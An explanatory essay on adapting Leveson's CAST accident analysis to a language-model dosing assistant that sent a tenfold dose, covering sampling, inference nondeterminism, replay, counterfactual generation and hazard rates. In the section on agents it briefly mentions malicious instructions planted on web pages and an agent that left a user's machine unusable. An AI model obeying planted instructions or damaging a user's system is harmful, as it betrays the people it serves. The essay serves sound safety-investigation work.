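# Analyzing stochastic model behavior as a propensity rather than a single failure event

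## What does CAST examine, and how does a language model produce an output?

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is a method for investigating accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, devised it and published a handbook for it in 2019. An investigator starts from a loss that has already happened and works out why the controls against it were inadequate. The method was developed around chemical plants, aircraft and trains.

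A large language model is a program that writes text by drawing one small piece after another from a probability distribution. When a product built on such a model gives someone a harmful answer, the model might repeat that answer only once in several hundred attempts at the same question. The standard CAST steps include no instructions for a controller whose commands are partly random, so the investigator has to decide how to handle one.

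In an invented case, a clinic runs an assistant, built on a language model, that answers 40,000 dosing questions a month. Its replies go straight to patients without a nurse or pharmacist reading them first. One reply contained an instruction to take 50 mg of a drug when the right dose was 5 mg. The clinic is the *operator* because it built the model into a product and decided what the product's outputs may do. The *developer* is the company that trained the model and serves it.

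In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* (2017), Leveson objects to saying that a person or a program "failed", because the word attaches a pejorative label without explaining why either did something dangerous. The natural first reaction to the assistant's behavior is to describe it this way.

### Failures and controls

Traditional accident analysis treats a loss as the end of a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the tank corrodes, the metal weakens, and the tank bursts at some operating pressure. Engineers using this approach try to make each failure less likely or put barriers between failures. In their handbook for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method related to CAST, Leveson and Thomas (2018) accept that this approach worked well enough for older electromechanical machines. They argue that it misses many accidents in systems with a lot of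 software.

One example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the landing legs registered touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced false signals in those sensors. This was expected, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though no part was broken.

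Leveson's alternative is a model of causation called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which underlies both STPA and CAST. Under STAMP, safety means keeping a system's behavior within certain limits, and losses happen when the controls do not enforce those limits. Component failures are one of several kinds of cause. Engineers use STPA before an accident to find the ways a loss could happen, and CAST afterwards to explain the loss that did. These methods already extend to clinical software. For example, the publication list of PSAS, MIT's group for this work, includes a report on clinical decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

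### The vocabulary, applied to the clinic

Leveson and Thomas define a *loss* as involving something stakeholders value, such as a life, property, a mission, or sensitive information. In the clinic, the loss is harm to a patient. A *hazard* is a system state that, together with some worst-case conditions in the environment, leads to a loss. The distinction exists because designers control only some of the conditions that lead to a loss. Engineers at a nuclear plant can't control the wind, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out, so the release is the hazard. Likewise, the clinic can't control whether a patient double-checks a dose, but it can control whether patients receive dosing instructions above the safe amount, so the hazard is that patients receive such instructions. If this patient noticed the error and took 5 mg, the event was a near miss, and the investigator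 can analyze it in the same way.

A *safety constraint* restates a hazard as something the system must prevent. Here, the clinic must not issue dosing instructions above the safe amount. Leveson and Thomas add constraints for when the hazard occurs anyway, so if a wrong dose goes out, someone must detect it and reach the patient in time. Because replies went straight to patients, it is hard to see who at the clinic could have enforced this second constraint.

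The *control structure* is the hierarchy of people, organizations and machines in which controllers send commands down to whatever they control and receive *feedback* from it. A first sketch for the clinic would put regulators at the top, followed by the developer and the clinic's management, then the assistant, then the patient. The sketch shows who can instruct whom but doesn't assume that anyone obeys, since pilots sometimes disregard air traffic control and patients sometimes disregard advice. Drawing the diagram can itself expose a flaw, such as a controller that issues commands but gets no feedback on their effects.

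Each controller acts on a *process model*, which is its representation of the thing it controls. For a person this is a mental model, and in conventional software it may be stored in a few program variables. Feedback keeps the process model current. Many accidents happen because the process model doesn't match the actual state of the process. For example, an operator may believe that a colleague has added the catalyst to the reactor when nobody has.

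The last concept is the *unsafe control action*, a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas give four types and illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brake controller.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide a necessary action | No braking during the landing roll, although the crew has armed the system |
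| The controller provides an action that leads to a hazard | Braking during a normal takeoff |
| The timing or order is wrong | Braking starts too late after touchdown |
| A continuous action lasts too long or stops too soon | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

They describe the four categories as provably complete, with subcases. One subcase of the second category is an action that is the right kind but excessive in amount. A tenfold dose seems to fit this subcase, but deciding how to word the unsafe control action for a language model is harder. In all four categories, whether an action is unsafe depends on context. Braking, for example, is necessary on landing but dangerous on takeoff. Designers would not have included an action that was unsafe in every context.

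The definition does not depend on likelihood. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method and decline to argue about whether the good or the bad outcome is more probable. If a brake command during takeoff can lead to a hazard, analysts list it even if pilots would usually catch it.

### Why did it seem right?

Leveson's analysis of the explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows what the vocabulary is for. On 3 June 2014 the plant was restarting after a short stop to replace catalyst pellets in a reactor. Operators were warming the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the pellets and formed gas, and the pressure rose. An automatic system then shut to keep liquid out of the flare that burns off the plant's waste gas, which trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), stresses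 that the safety features had worked as designed until the vessels gave way.

No equipment had broken, but the operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms. Leveson asks what they believed at the time, where another report might only recommend discipline or more training. The operators thought alarms and pressure swings were normal during a startup. They also thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Nobody had trained them to start up the plant. Like the plant's designers, they were sure that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. This had been true when it was tested, but the composition of the catalyst had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests.

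Given those beliefs, adding heat was reasonable. Investigators can then trace each belief to its source. The missing rate display leads them to the designers, the startup instructions to the managers who let inexperienced operators write them, and the catalyst to a company procedure for managing change that people did not follow, even after similar incidents at other Shell installations. Asking "What broke?" would not uncover these factors, which is the practical reason to ask "Why did this seem right to the controller?"

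Hindsight bias is another reason for this approach. After an accident, the decisive piece of information stands out, and an investigator who knows the outcome tends to judge people for having missed it. Leveson treats phrases such as "she should have" as symptoms of this bias. To counter it, the safety writer Sidney Dekker, whose work she draws on, asks how the world looked to these people at the time, what cues they got and when, and what they were trying to achieve. His questions appear in O'Reilly's *Put Data in Context*, an extract from his field guide.

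Sometimes the answer calls for a completely different repair. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals in the real aircraft did not. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, and without that cue the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Changing the simulator's software was therefore a better fix than the more obvious remedies of stronger pedals or stricter instructions for the pilots.

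### The five parts of an analysis

Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, which carries Joel Parker Henderson's summary of the handbook, lists five parts.

1. Assemble basic information. The investigator defines the system and its boundary, describes the loss, identifies the hazards and constraints, and sets out the events without conclusions or blame. The physical equipment and its safeguards get their own examination. So does the list of open questions, which grows from here on.
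2. Model the control structure that existed for this type of hazard.
3. Analyze each component. For every person, machine or organization in the structure, the investigator explains what it contributed to the loss and why it behaved as it did.
4. Identify flaws in the structure as a whole. These cut across components: poor communication, a weak system for storing and sharing safety information, culture, economic pressure, changes over time.
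5. Create an improvement program. This means recommendations, people responsible for carrying them out, and feedback that shows whether the changes strengthened the controls.

The third part is hard to apply to a language model. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the investigator records each component's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the contextual reasons for its behavior, and the contributing flaws in its mental or process model. The investigator could, at least in principle, fill in all four entries for the Moerdijk operators by talking to them. For a brake controller, an engineer can read the code and variables. For the clinic's assistant, the last two entries depend on how a language model produces its output.

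### How a language model produces a reply

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Its *context* is everything it receives before the output: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any stored memory, and any documents or tool results that the product adds. The model uses the context to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next.

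A function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to one. $T$ is the *temperature*, a positive number that someone sets: usually the operator, or the developer by default. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position. This repeats until the reply is complete.

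Suppose the clinic's assistant has written "The recommended dose is" and only two continuations are in play, "5 mg" with a score of 8.0 and "50 mg" with a score of 2.2. (A real model would split these into smaller tokens and would have a vocabulary of many thousands.) With two candidates the formula reduces to the gap between the scores:

$$p(\text{50 mg}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(8.0-2.2)/T}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{5.8/T}}$$

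| Temperature | Odds in favor of "5 mg" | Probability of "50 mg" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 109,000 to 1 | about 0.001% |
| 1 | about 330 to 1 | about 0.3% |
| 1.5 | about 48 to 1 | about 2% |

The scores are the same in every row. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 makes the wrong dose roughly two thousand times as likely, with no change to the model's training or the patient's question. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the highest-scoring token approaches 100%. Products that offer a temperature of zero pick that token directly, though small numerical differences in the computation can still change the text. Many products also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. A rule that keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 95% would remove "50 mg" here at all three temperatures.

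Lowering the temperature makes the model more consistent, which is safe only when the right answer has the higher score. If the two scores were swapped, so that "50 mg" had 8.0, the model would almost always give the tenfold dose at a temperature of 0.5.

The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid \text{context}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid \text{context}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

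An unlucky early draw therefore affects later ones. Once the model has written "50 mg", it scores every later token in a context that contains "50 mg", so the rest of the reply may well agree with it, down to how many tablets make up the dose. A patient who reads the finished text cannot tell that one number in it had only a 0.3% chance of being drawn.

### Where the reasons run out

In part three, the investigator turns to the assistant and asks why 50 mg seemed right. In the numbers above, the model scored 5 mg far higher, so 50 mg did not seem right. The assistant gave that dose because the random draw selected it.

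Much of what surrounds that draw still has ordinary causes, which CAST handles well. Something in the training data or the context gave "50 mg" a score of 2.2 rather than a far lower one; perhaps the context included a leaflet for another drug. Someone chose the temperature or accepted the default. Someone also decided to send replies to patients without anyone reading them first, presumably based on a belief about how often they would be wrong, which is a process model in CAST's terms.

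The sampler's random draw fits Leveson's theory badly. Leveson and Thomas call something stochastic if a probability distribution describes it and nobody can predict it precisely. Methods that calculate the probability of failures have to assume that failures are stochastic, and they object that software and humans do not satisfy this assumption. Leveson's 2026 paper repeats the point about computers, which do not wear out or randomly stop working; software causes losses when it does what its developers intended and that behavior is unsafe. The clinic's assistant matches only half of this description. Its sampler did what the developer built it to do, so nothing failed, but its output is stochastic by Leveson and Thomas's definition. Leveson also defines risk by how effectively the controls can enforce the safety constraints, and expressly not by the probability and severity of failures.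 An investigator who writes "0.3%" into a CAST analysis is therefore adding a kind of quantity that Leveson deliberately left out.

Leveson reports that, according to the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, investigators so often name an operator as the cause because it is hard to keep tracing causes back "through" a human. Investigators using CAST get past that point by asking for the operator's reasons. When they ask why a language model gave a particular sampled reply, they can trace it back to the model's scores and the sampling settings. Those explain why the wrong dose had a 0.3% chance on this question, but nothing further explains why it came up this time.

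## Why can an incident not be replayed exactly?

An investigator who cannot say why the 50 mg dose appeared this time will want to reproduce it. With conventional software, an engineer can often reproduce a fault by running the program again on the same input. For the clinic's assistant, a *replay* would have to reproduce the recorded reply token by token. This would require the same random numbers as the original run, and the computed scores would have to match almost to the last digit. If the assistant also looked things up, the pages it found would need to have the same content as on the day of the incident.

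### Random numbers and seeds

Serving software draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator. This algorithm turns a starting value, the *seed*, into a sequence of numbers that look random, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the clinic had recorded the seed, the investigator could restart the generator from it, supply the same context, and expect the same draws.

Replaying an incident from its seed works only if each token receives the same random number as before. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that a change in the order of computation can disturb the sequence of random numbers even with a fixed seed. Other customers' requests can also disturb it. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested seeded requests on SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, in its mode for reproducible output. The text stayed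 the same when every request used temperature sampling, but it changed in all 20 test cases in which one neighboring request used a different sampling rule, such as always taking the top token. The seed in the clinic's log might therefore be useless without the sampling settings of other customers' requests that were processed at the same time.

### Rounding, and the other requests on the server

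Even with the right random numbers, the model's scores may differ slightly from one run to the next. Computers store these scores in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three digits, where 1230 + 23.4 is stored as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Since rounding can happen at every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. For example, an ordinary computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. When the lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

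A language model computes its scores from very long sums, and the scores can vary between runs on the same input. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this variation mostly doesn't come from the parallel design of GPUs, the chips that run most of these models, although many engineers have blamed it. A GPU runs thousands of calculations at once, and they may finish in any order, but if it multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, it gets the same answer every time, to the last bit.

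The order depends on the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. With a large batch, the software can give each processor core whole sums to work on. With a small one, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum into parts and adds the parts at the end. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same question can get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight. The server is deterministic in the sense that it would repeat its outputs if all its customers sent exactly the same requests again. To replay the incident exactly, the clinic's investigator would have to reconstruct what everyone else was asking the server at the time.

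A different GPU, or a new version of the mathematical software that runs on it, can also change the rounding. The developer may replace either without telling the operator.

### A near-tie at temperature 0

Most rounding differences are far too small to change a token, but they can do so when two tokens are nearly tied. In the clinic example, "5 mg" led "50 mg" by 5.8 points, a gap no plausible rounding error would close.

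Yuan and colleagues show one such case, in which a model answered the same question on two different setups. The replies matched up to one position, where the model computed these probabilities:

| Next token | First setup | Second setup |
|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |

At temperature 0, the first reply therefore continued with "know" and the second with "have". If the software had been sampling, a fixed seed would not have guaranteed the same word. Suppose it drew 0.48 both times and chose "know" whenever the draw was less than that token's probability. The first reply would get "know", because 0.48 is less than 0.4975, and the second would get "have".

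In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly two replies diverge after such a split. They ran 350 requests one at a time through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, then repeated them on a server handling six requests a second. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, and some replies matched for all 512. But after the first differing token, most replies matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

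Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. When one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered a set of mathematics problems in BF16, over 90% of its answers diverged somewhere across the setups. BF16 is a common 16-bit number format that keeps only 7 binary digits after the leading one. In FP32, which keeps 23, only 2.2% diverged. But FP32 doubles the memory and running time, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits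 and calculating in 32. This kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

How much this matters for safety depends on whether a different text leads to a different outcome. Xin and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,319 school-level mathematics problems, at temperature 0 and under three levels of server load. The wording changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, and overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. The reasoning model in Yuan and colleagues' study was much less stable. On 30 harder competition problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups, roughly what it would be if a coin toss decided whether each answer was right. When they instead sampled 64 answers per problem and averaged the results, the spread across six setups fell to about 0.4 points, so the model's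 success rate was fairly repeatable even though its individual answers were not.

### What does reproducible serving cost?

Engineers can remove the batch effect by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such *batch-invariant* software, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman replies were identical. The standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies from a smaller model, while the lab's first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds and an improved version took 42.

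SGLang's developers built their reproducible mode on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM, another popular open-source program, has a similar mode. It needs particular hardware, and whoever runs the server has to switch it on, according to the project's *Batch Invariance*.

Both modes can slow generation considerably. Gond and colleagues found that when one request out of 11 needed reproducible output, the whole server slowed from 931 tokens a second to 415. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant operations reduce throughput by up to 74%. Xin and colleagues measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the usual time per token on two larger models.

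The overhead of reproducible output is falling, though. Gond and colleagues' system checks and corrects only the requests that need reproducible output, so the others avoid most of the overhead. Xin and colleagues' system keeps most of the fast calculations and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch, which reduces the time per token to 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard. They also replayed 512 seeded answers at temperature 1, and all of them matched bit for bit even though the surrounding requests had changed. The guarantee holds only for the same model, hardware arrangement and settings.

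Exact replay is therefore possible for a chatbot if someone arranged for it before the incident, but usually nobody did. Gond and colleagues suggest that the overhead may be why reproducible serving is still used mostly for debugging and verification. A clinic that rents its model from a developer also can't turn on reproducible serving itself.

### When the world has changed

An *agent* is a system in which the model acts through tools such as a browser or a code editor, often over many steps. Whatever the tools return becomes part of the model's context for later steps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up each customer's order history. The lookup service limits how many requests it accepts, so the agent sometimes can't get the history and offers generic advice instead. An investigator who reruns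 the case at a quiet time will get good advice and may never discover the problem.

Web pages change too. If the clinic's assistant had taken its 50 mg from an online drug reference that has since corrected the entry, a rerun would find 5 mg. Someone who planted malicious instructions on a page can delete them. Sometimes the agent has altered something the investigator needs. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had access to a user's machine and left it unusable. Repeating that run would require a copy of the machine from before the damage.

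If the operator saved every tool result, the investigator can feed those back to the agent in place of live ones. This works until the agent does something new. Suppose two options were almost equally likely at step 12, and in the replay the agent picks the other one and searches for a different drug name. The saved results contain no answer to that search, so the investigator has to query today's web or make up a plausible result. Other agents make replay harder because their replies are also sampled, and they would respond differently to a changed message.

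### Scoring the recorded reply

An investigator who has the model's weights, the full context and the original sampling settings can still calculate how likely the recorded reply was. The investigator feeds the recorded tokens to the model in order and multiplies together the probability of each.

The individual token probabilities are often more informative than their product. If "50 mg" has a probability of 0.3% and the tokens around it are mostly above 80%, the investigator has found the rare draw. If "50 mg" has a probability of 97%, the investigator should look for what made the wrong dose so likely. The cause may be earlier in the text. If the model has already written that the patient should take ten 5 mg tablets, it will almost certainly give the total as 50 mg, so the unlikely token could be "ten".

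A probability of zero is also useful. If the log lists the 95% rule described earlier, which would have discarded "50 mg", either the log is wrong or the model computed quite different scores on the day. At temperature 0, every token has a probability of one or zero, so the investigator should look at the gap between the top two scores at each position instead. Where that gap is very small, the batch could have determined which token the model chose.

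Rounding also affects this calculation. When Xin and colleagues recomputed token probabilities with different software from that used to generate the text, at most 47.7% matched bit for bit. This would prevent an exact replay, but it hardly matters when distinguishing a probability of 0.3% from one of 97%.

It is tempting to report the probability of the whole text as the assistant's *propensity* to give a dangerous dose. Here propensity means the probability that this model version, with these settings, produces a hazardous output in this context. The two numbers can be wildly different. Take the reply from "The recommended dose is" onwards, and suppose that "50 mg" has a probability of 0.3% and that the next 150 tokens average 90% each (as a geometric mean). The probability of that exact text is

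$$0.003 \times 0.9^{150} \approx 4 \times 10^{-10}$$

If all of the clinic's 40,000 monthly questions were this one, patients would see that exact text about once in 5,000 years, but they would see "50 mg" about 120 times a month. The exact text of a correct reply is also improbable. A reply of the same length that starts with "5 mg" would have a probability of about 1 in 7 million.

What matters to patients is the total over every reply that would do the same harm. If $H$ is the set of those replies and $c$ is the context, the propensity is

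$$P(\text{hazard} \mid c) = \sum_{y \in H} p(y \mid c)$$

The probability of the recorded text is one term in this sum, so it sets a lower limit on the propensity, usually one too low to be useful. The replies in $H$ could say "take 50 mg", or "ten 5 mg tablets", or "one tablet" next to the wrong strength. A reply that gives "50 mg" and immediately corrects it might not belong in $H$. In the Feynman experiment, which used harmless text, no single version made up more than 7.8% of the 1,000 replies, but all of them said he was born in New York. Nobody can list every member of $H$, so the investigator has to generate many replies and count the harmful ones.

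### Reusing the random draw

A CAST investigator may also want to ask about the one reply that reached the patient. If the context contained a leaflet for another drug, for example, the investigator may ask whether the patient would have received the right dose without it. Deleting the leaflet and running the model again does not answer this, because the new run makes a new random draw. That run would almost certainly have given the correct 5 mg even with the leaflet still there.

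Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, hold the draw fixed while they change the text. They rely on a known way of sampling, the *Gumbel-max trick*. For each candidate token $v$ at position $t$, the software draws a random number $g_{t,v}$ from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. It adds this noise to the token's score and takes the highest total:

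$$y_t = \arg\max_v \left( \frac{z_v}{T} + g_{t,v} \right)$$

This gives every token exactly the same probability as the softmax formula. Because all the randomness is now in the noise, the software can save the noise and reuse it with different scores.

For the clinic's reply, suppose that the temperature was 1 and the noise was 0.1 for "5 mg" and 6.4 for "50 mg":

| Context | Total for "5 mg" | Total for "50 mg" | Token chosen |
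|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 8.0 + 0.1 = 8.1 | 2.2 + 6.4 = 8.6 | "50 mg" |
| Without the leaflet, if the score of "50 mg" falls to 1.0 | 8.1 | 1.0 + 6.4 = 7.4 | "5 mg" |
| Without the leaflet, if the score falls only to 2.0 | 8.1 | 2.0 + 6.4 = 8.4 | "50 mg" |

In the second row, removing the leaflet would have prevented this particular error but would not have made the assistant safe, because "50 mg" would still have a probability of about 0.09%.

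Reusing the seed is not enough, because the changed context can cause the random number generator to start at a different point, and each token then gets noise that was originally used for another. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the generator's internal state at every token, which takes far less space than storing the noise for the whole vocabulary. They tested the method on two small models by changing one token in replies to 2,000 questions and regenerating the rest. The new endings stayed closer to the old ones with the original noise than with fresh noise. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same procedure to student writing.

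If nobody saved the noise, an investigator can infer what it might have been. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) work backwards from the text. The recorded token at each position must have had the highest total of model score and noise, which rules out most combinations of noise. They sample from the remaining combinations, which gives a range of possible answers, whereas saved noise would give only one. In one test, they edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome and asked how 75 sentences that put it in Paris would have read if the edited model had produced them. The museum's location changed in 54.6% of the sentences, and unrelated details often changed as well.

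Both methods depend on an assumption about how the sampler works. Software might draw a number between 0 and 1 and divide that range among the tokens in the order "5 mg" (50%), "50 mg" (30%), "ask a pharmacist" (20%). A draw of 0.75 then gives "50 mg". If a changed prompt shifts ten percentage points from "5 mg" to "ask a pharmacist", the section for "50 mg" moves from 0.5–0.8 to 0.4–0.7, and the same draw gives "ask a pharmacist". But if the software had listed "ask a pharmacist" first and "50 mg" last, a draw of 0.75 would give "50 mg" both before and after the change. The probabilities are identical under both orders, so an investigator testing from outside could not determine which answer is right, however many tests they ran.

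The Gumbel method settles this by choosing a rule that keeps the original token unless another token's probability has risen relative to the original's. If "A" won at 60% to 40%, it still wins at 70% to 30%. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that this rule won't suit every application, and that it may fail when the software discards unlikely tokens before drawing. If the clinic's software didn't use a Gumbel sampler, a Gumbel calculation describes what a different sampler would have done with the same probabilities.

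With only two candidate tokens, an investigator who knows the probability of the error with and without the leaflet can apply the inferred-noise method without reconstructing any noise. The leaflet raised the probability of "50 mg" from 0.09% to 0.3%, so about 30% of the noise that produces "50 mg" with the leaflet would also produce it without. The chance that removing the leaflet would have prevented this error is therefore about 70%, or one minus the ratio of the two probabilities.

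## Why analyze the rate of a hazardous output rather than the single instance?

By the calculation above, removing the leaflet would have had about a 70% chance of preventing this patient's wrong dose, so the clinic's manager might well decide to remove leaflets from every context. Suppose that 1,000 of the 40,000 monthly questions arrive with a leaflet for another drug, and that the chance of a tenfold dose is 0.3% for each question with a leaflet and 0.09% for each question without one. Each month the assistant would send about 3 wrong doses with a leaflet in the context and 35 without one. Removing every leaflet would prevent about 2 of those 38 wrong doses.

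Both figures are correct. The 70% applies to a reply already sent, while the 2 in 38 applies to future replies. The investigator needs rates to calculate the 2 in 38.

### Defining the propensity

The propensity depends on the model version $v$ and the settings $s$ as well as the context $c$, so its full form is

$$P(y \in H \mid c, v, s)$$

where $H$ is again the set of hazardous outputs. For an agent, the output $y$ is a complete run. The settings include the temperature and any rule that discards unlikely tokens. They leave out the seed and the other requests on the server, which vary from one request to the next without anyone at the clinic choosing them.

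A propensity differs from a frequency, which is the share of wrong doses among the replies the clinic sent. If 100 patients a month ask this question and the propensity is 0.3%, about 74% of months will have no wrong doses. The frequency is 0% in those months and at least 1% in the others, even though the assistant has not changed.

The philosopher Karl Popper drew this distinction in 1959. He imagined a long series of throws with a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. The fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six, because the probability depends on the arrangement that produced the throw. Defining probability as the frequency in the series would wrongly make that chance one in four. Popper called the arrangement's disposition to produce a result a propensity and argued that even a single throw has one. The clinic would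 face the same problem if the developer had sent three of its requests to a different model version.

Philosophers have raised several objections to single-case propensities. One is that the idea is empty, like explaining a sleeping pill by its power to cause sleep. Another is that nobody can test a propensity that depends on every circumstance of an event, since those circumstances never recur. In a deterministic world, such a propensity would always be either zero or one.

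These objections are weaker for a language model, because its software computes the token probabilities explicitly and anyone with the same model version can send it the same context ten thousand times. The assistant's reply was deterministic in a sense, since the random seed and the batch of requests processed together fixed it. But the clinic can't choose the seed or the other requests in the batch, so a probability that averages over them is more useful to it than one that is always zero or one.

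Paul Humphreys, another philosopher, pointed out in 1985 that propensities, unlike probabilities, cannot be reversed. An investigator can calculate the chance that a leaflet was present given a wrong dose, but a wrong dose has no tendency to put a leaflet into a context that came before it. The two directions are easy to confuse. In the clinic's figures, a leaflet more than triples the chance of a wrong dose, yet only about 8% of wrong doses involve a leaflet.

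### Propensity as a trait

Some researchers use "propensity" to mean a lasting characteristic of a model. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. It builds on *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which treats a propensity as a latent trait, a position on a scale that researchers infer from many answers because they can't observe it directly.

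More ability generally helps with a task, but it is possible to have too much or too little of a trait such as risk aversion. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and multiply two S-shaped curves:

$$P(\text{success}) = A \, \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big) \, \sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

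Here $\theta$ is the model's position on the scale and $a$ sets how steep the curves are. The first curve is low when the model has too little of the trait, and the second is low when it has too much. The factor $A$ scales the result so that success is certain in the middle of the band.

One example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless model takes the $500 gamble, and an overcautious one takes the $10. Suppose the limits for risk aversion are −3 and 1, and the basic steepness is 1. Under the adjusted formula, a model at −1 then has a 100% chance of success. The chance is about 54% at the upper limit and about 17% one level beyond it.

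Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of models towards either end of four trait scales. Trait estimates from one set of questions predicted the models' behavior on other tasks, and combining these estimates with measures of ability gave better predictions than either alone. The researchers report this improvement for the tendency to answer without knowing, which is relevant to a dosing assistant. Their tests included questions whose answers were missing from the text supplied.

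The scales are still fairly rough. When Romero and colleagues had a language model judge the limits for 8,374 new test items, it matched the intended limits exactly for only 30.5%, though it came within one level on both limits for 83.2%.

A trait might help the investigator explain why the assistant makes similar mistakes with different drugs, or predict mistakes with drugs that nobody has tested. But the same trait produces different error rates in different contexts, and the clinic's safety constraint concerns the doses it sends, so the investigator still needs the probability of a wrong dose. "Propensity" here means that probability, unless a source uses the word differently.

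### The argument for rates

The case for studying the distribution of replies has three premises.

1. The reply that reached the patient was one of several that the same assistant could have given to the same message.
2. The clinic's safety constraint must hold for every reply from now on, and each one will be a new draw.
3. The clinic has to choose its prompt, settings and checks before it knows what the next draw will be.

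The clinic therefore has to change the distribution of replies that patients receive after any checks on the assistant's output. A program that blocks doses above a maximum acts on individual replies, but someone has to design it before those replies exist.

The premise that the assistant could have answered differently needs testing, because the transcript could look the same whether the assistant gives "50 mg" 97% of the time in this context or 0.3% of the time. If the rate is 97%, the recorded reply is typical, and studying it will lead to much the same repairs as studying the distribution. If the rate is 0.3%, the repairs may be quite different, since lowering the temperature would help at that rate but not at 97%.

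The premises are enough to determine what the clinic should change, but they don't show that the distribution is also what the investigator should *explain*. That conclusion depends on the earlier finding that nothing explains why the wrong dose appeared this time except its probability. If there were a further reason, the investigator would have to look for it.

Another reason to measure a rate is that this reply reached the investigator because it was the bad one among 40,000. If an auditor had instead picked one reply at random and found a tenfold dose, that alone would suggest that the error was common.

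| True rate of wrong doses | Chance that a randomly chosen reply is wrong | Chance of at least one wrong reply in 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 97 in 100 | 97% | over 99.9% |

The clinic could expect at least one wrong dose in a month at any error rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher, so seeing one gives almost no information about which of those rates is the true one. Reports also depend on what people notice. A patient who normally takes one tablet will probably question being told to take ten, but may not question being told to take two. The clinic's incident file could therefore make the assistant's errors look rarer and more extreme than they are.

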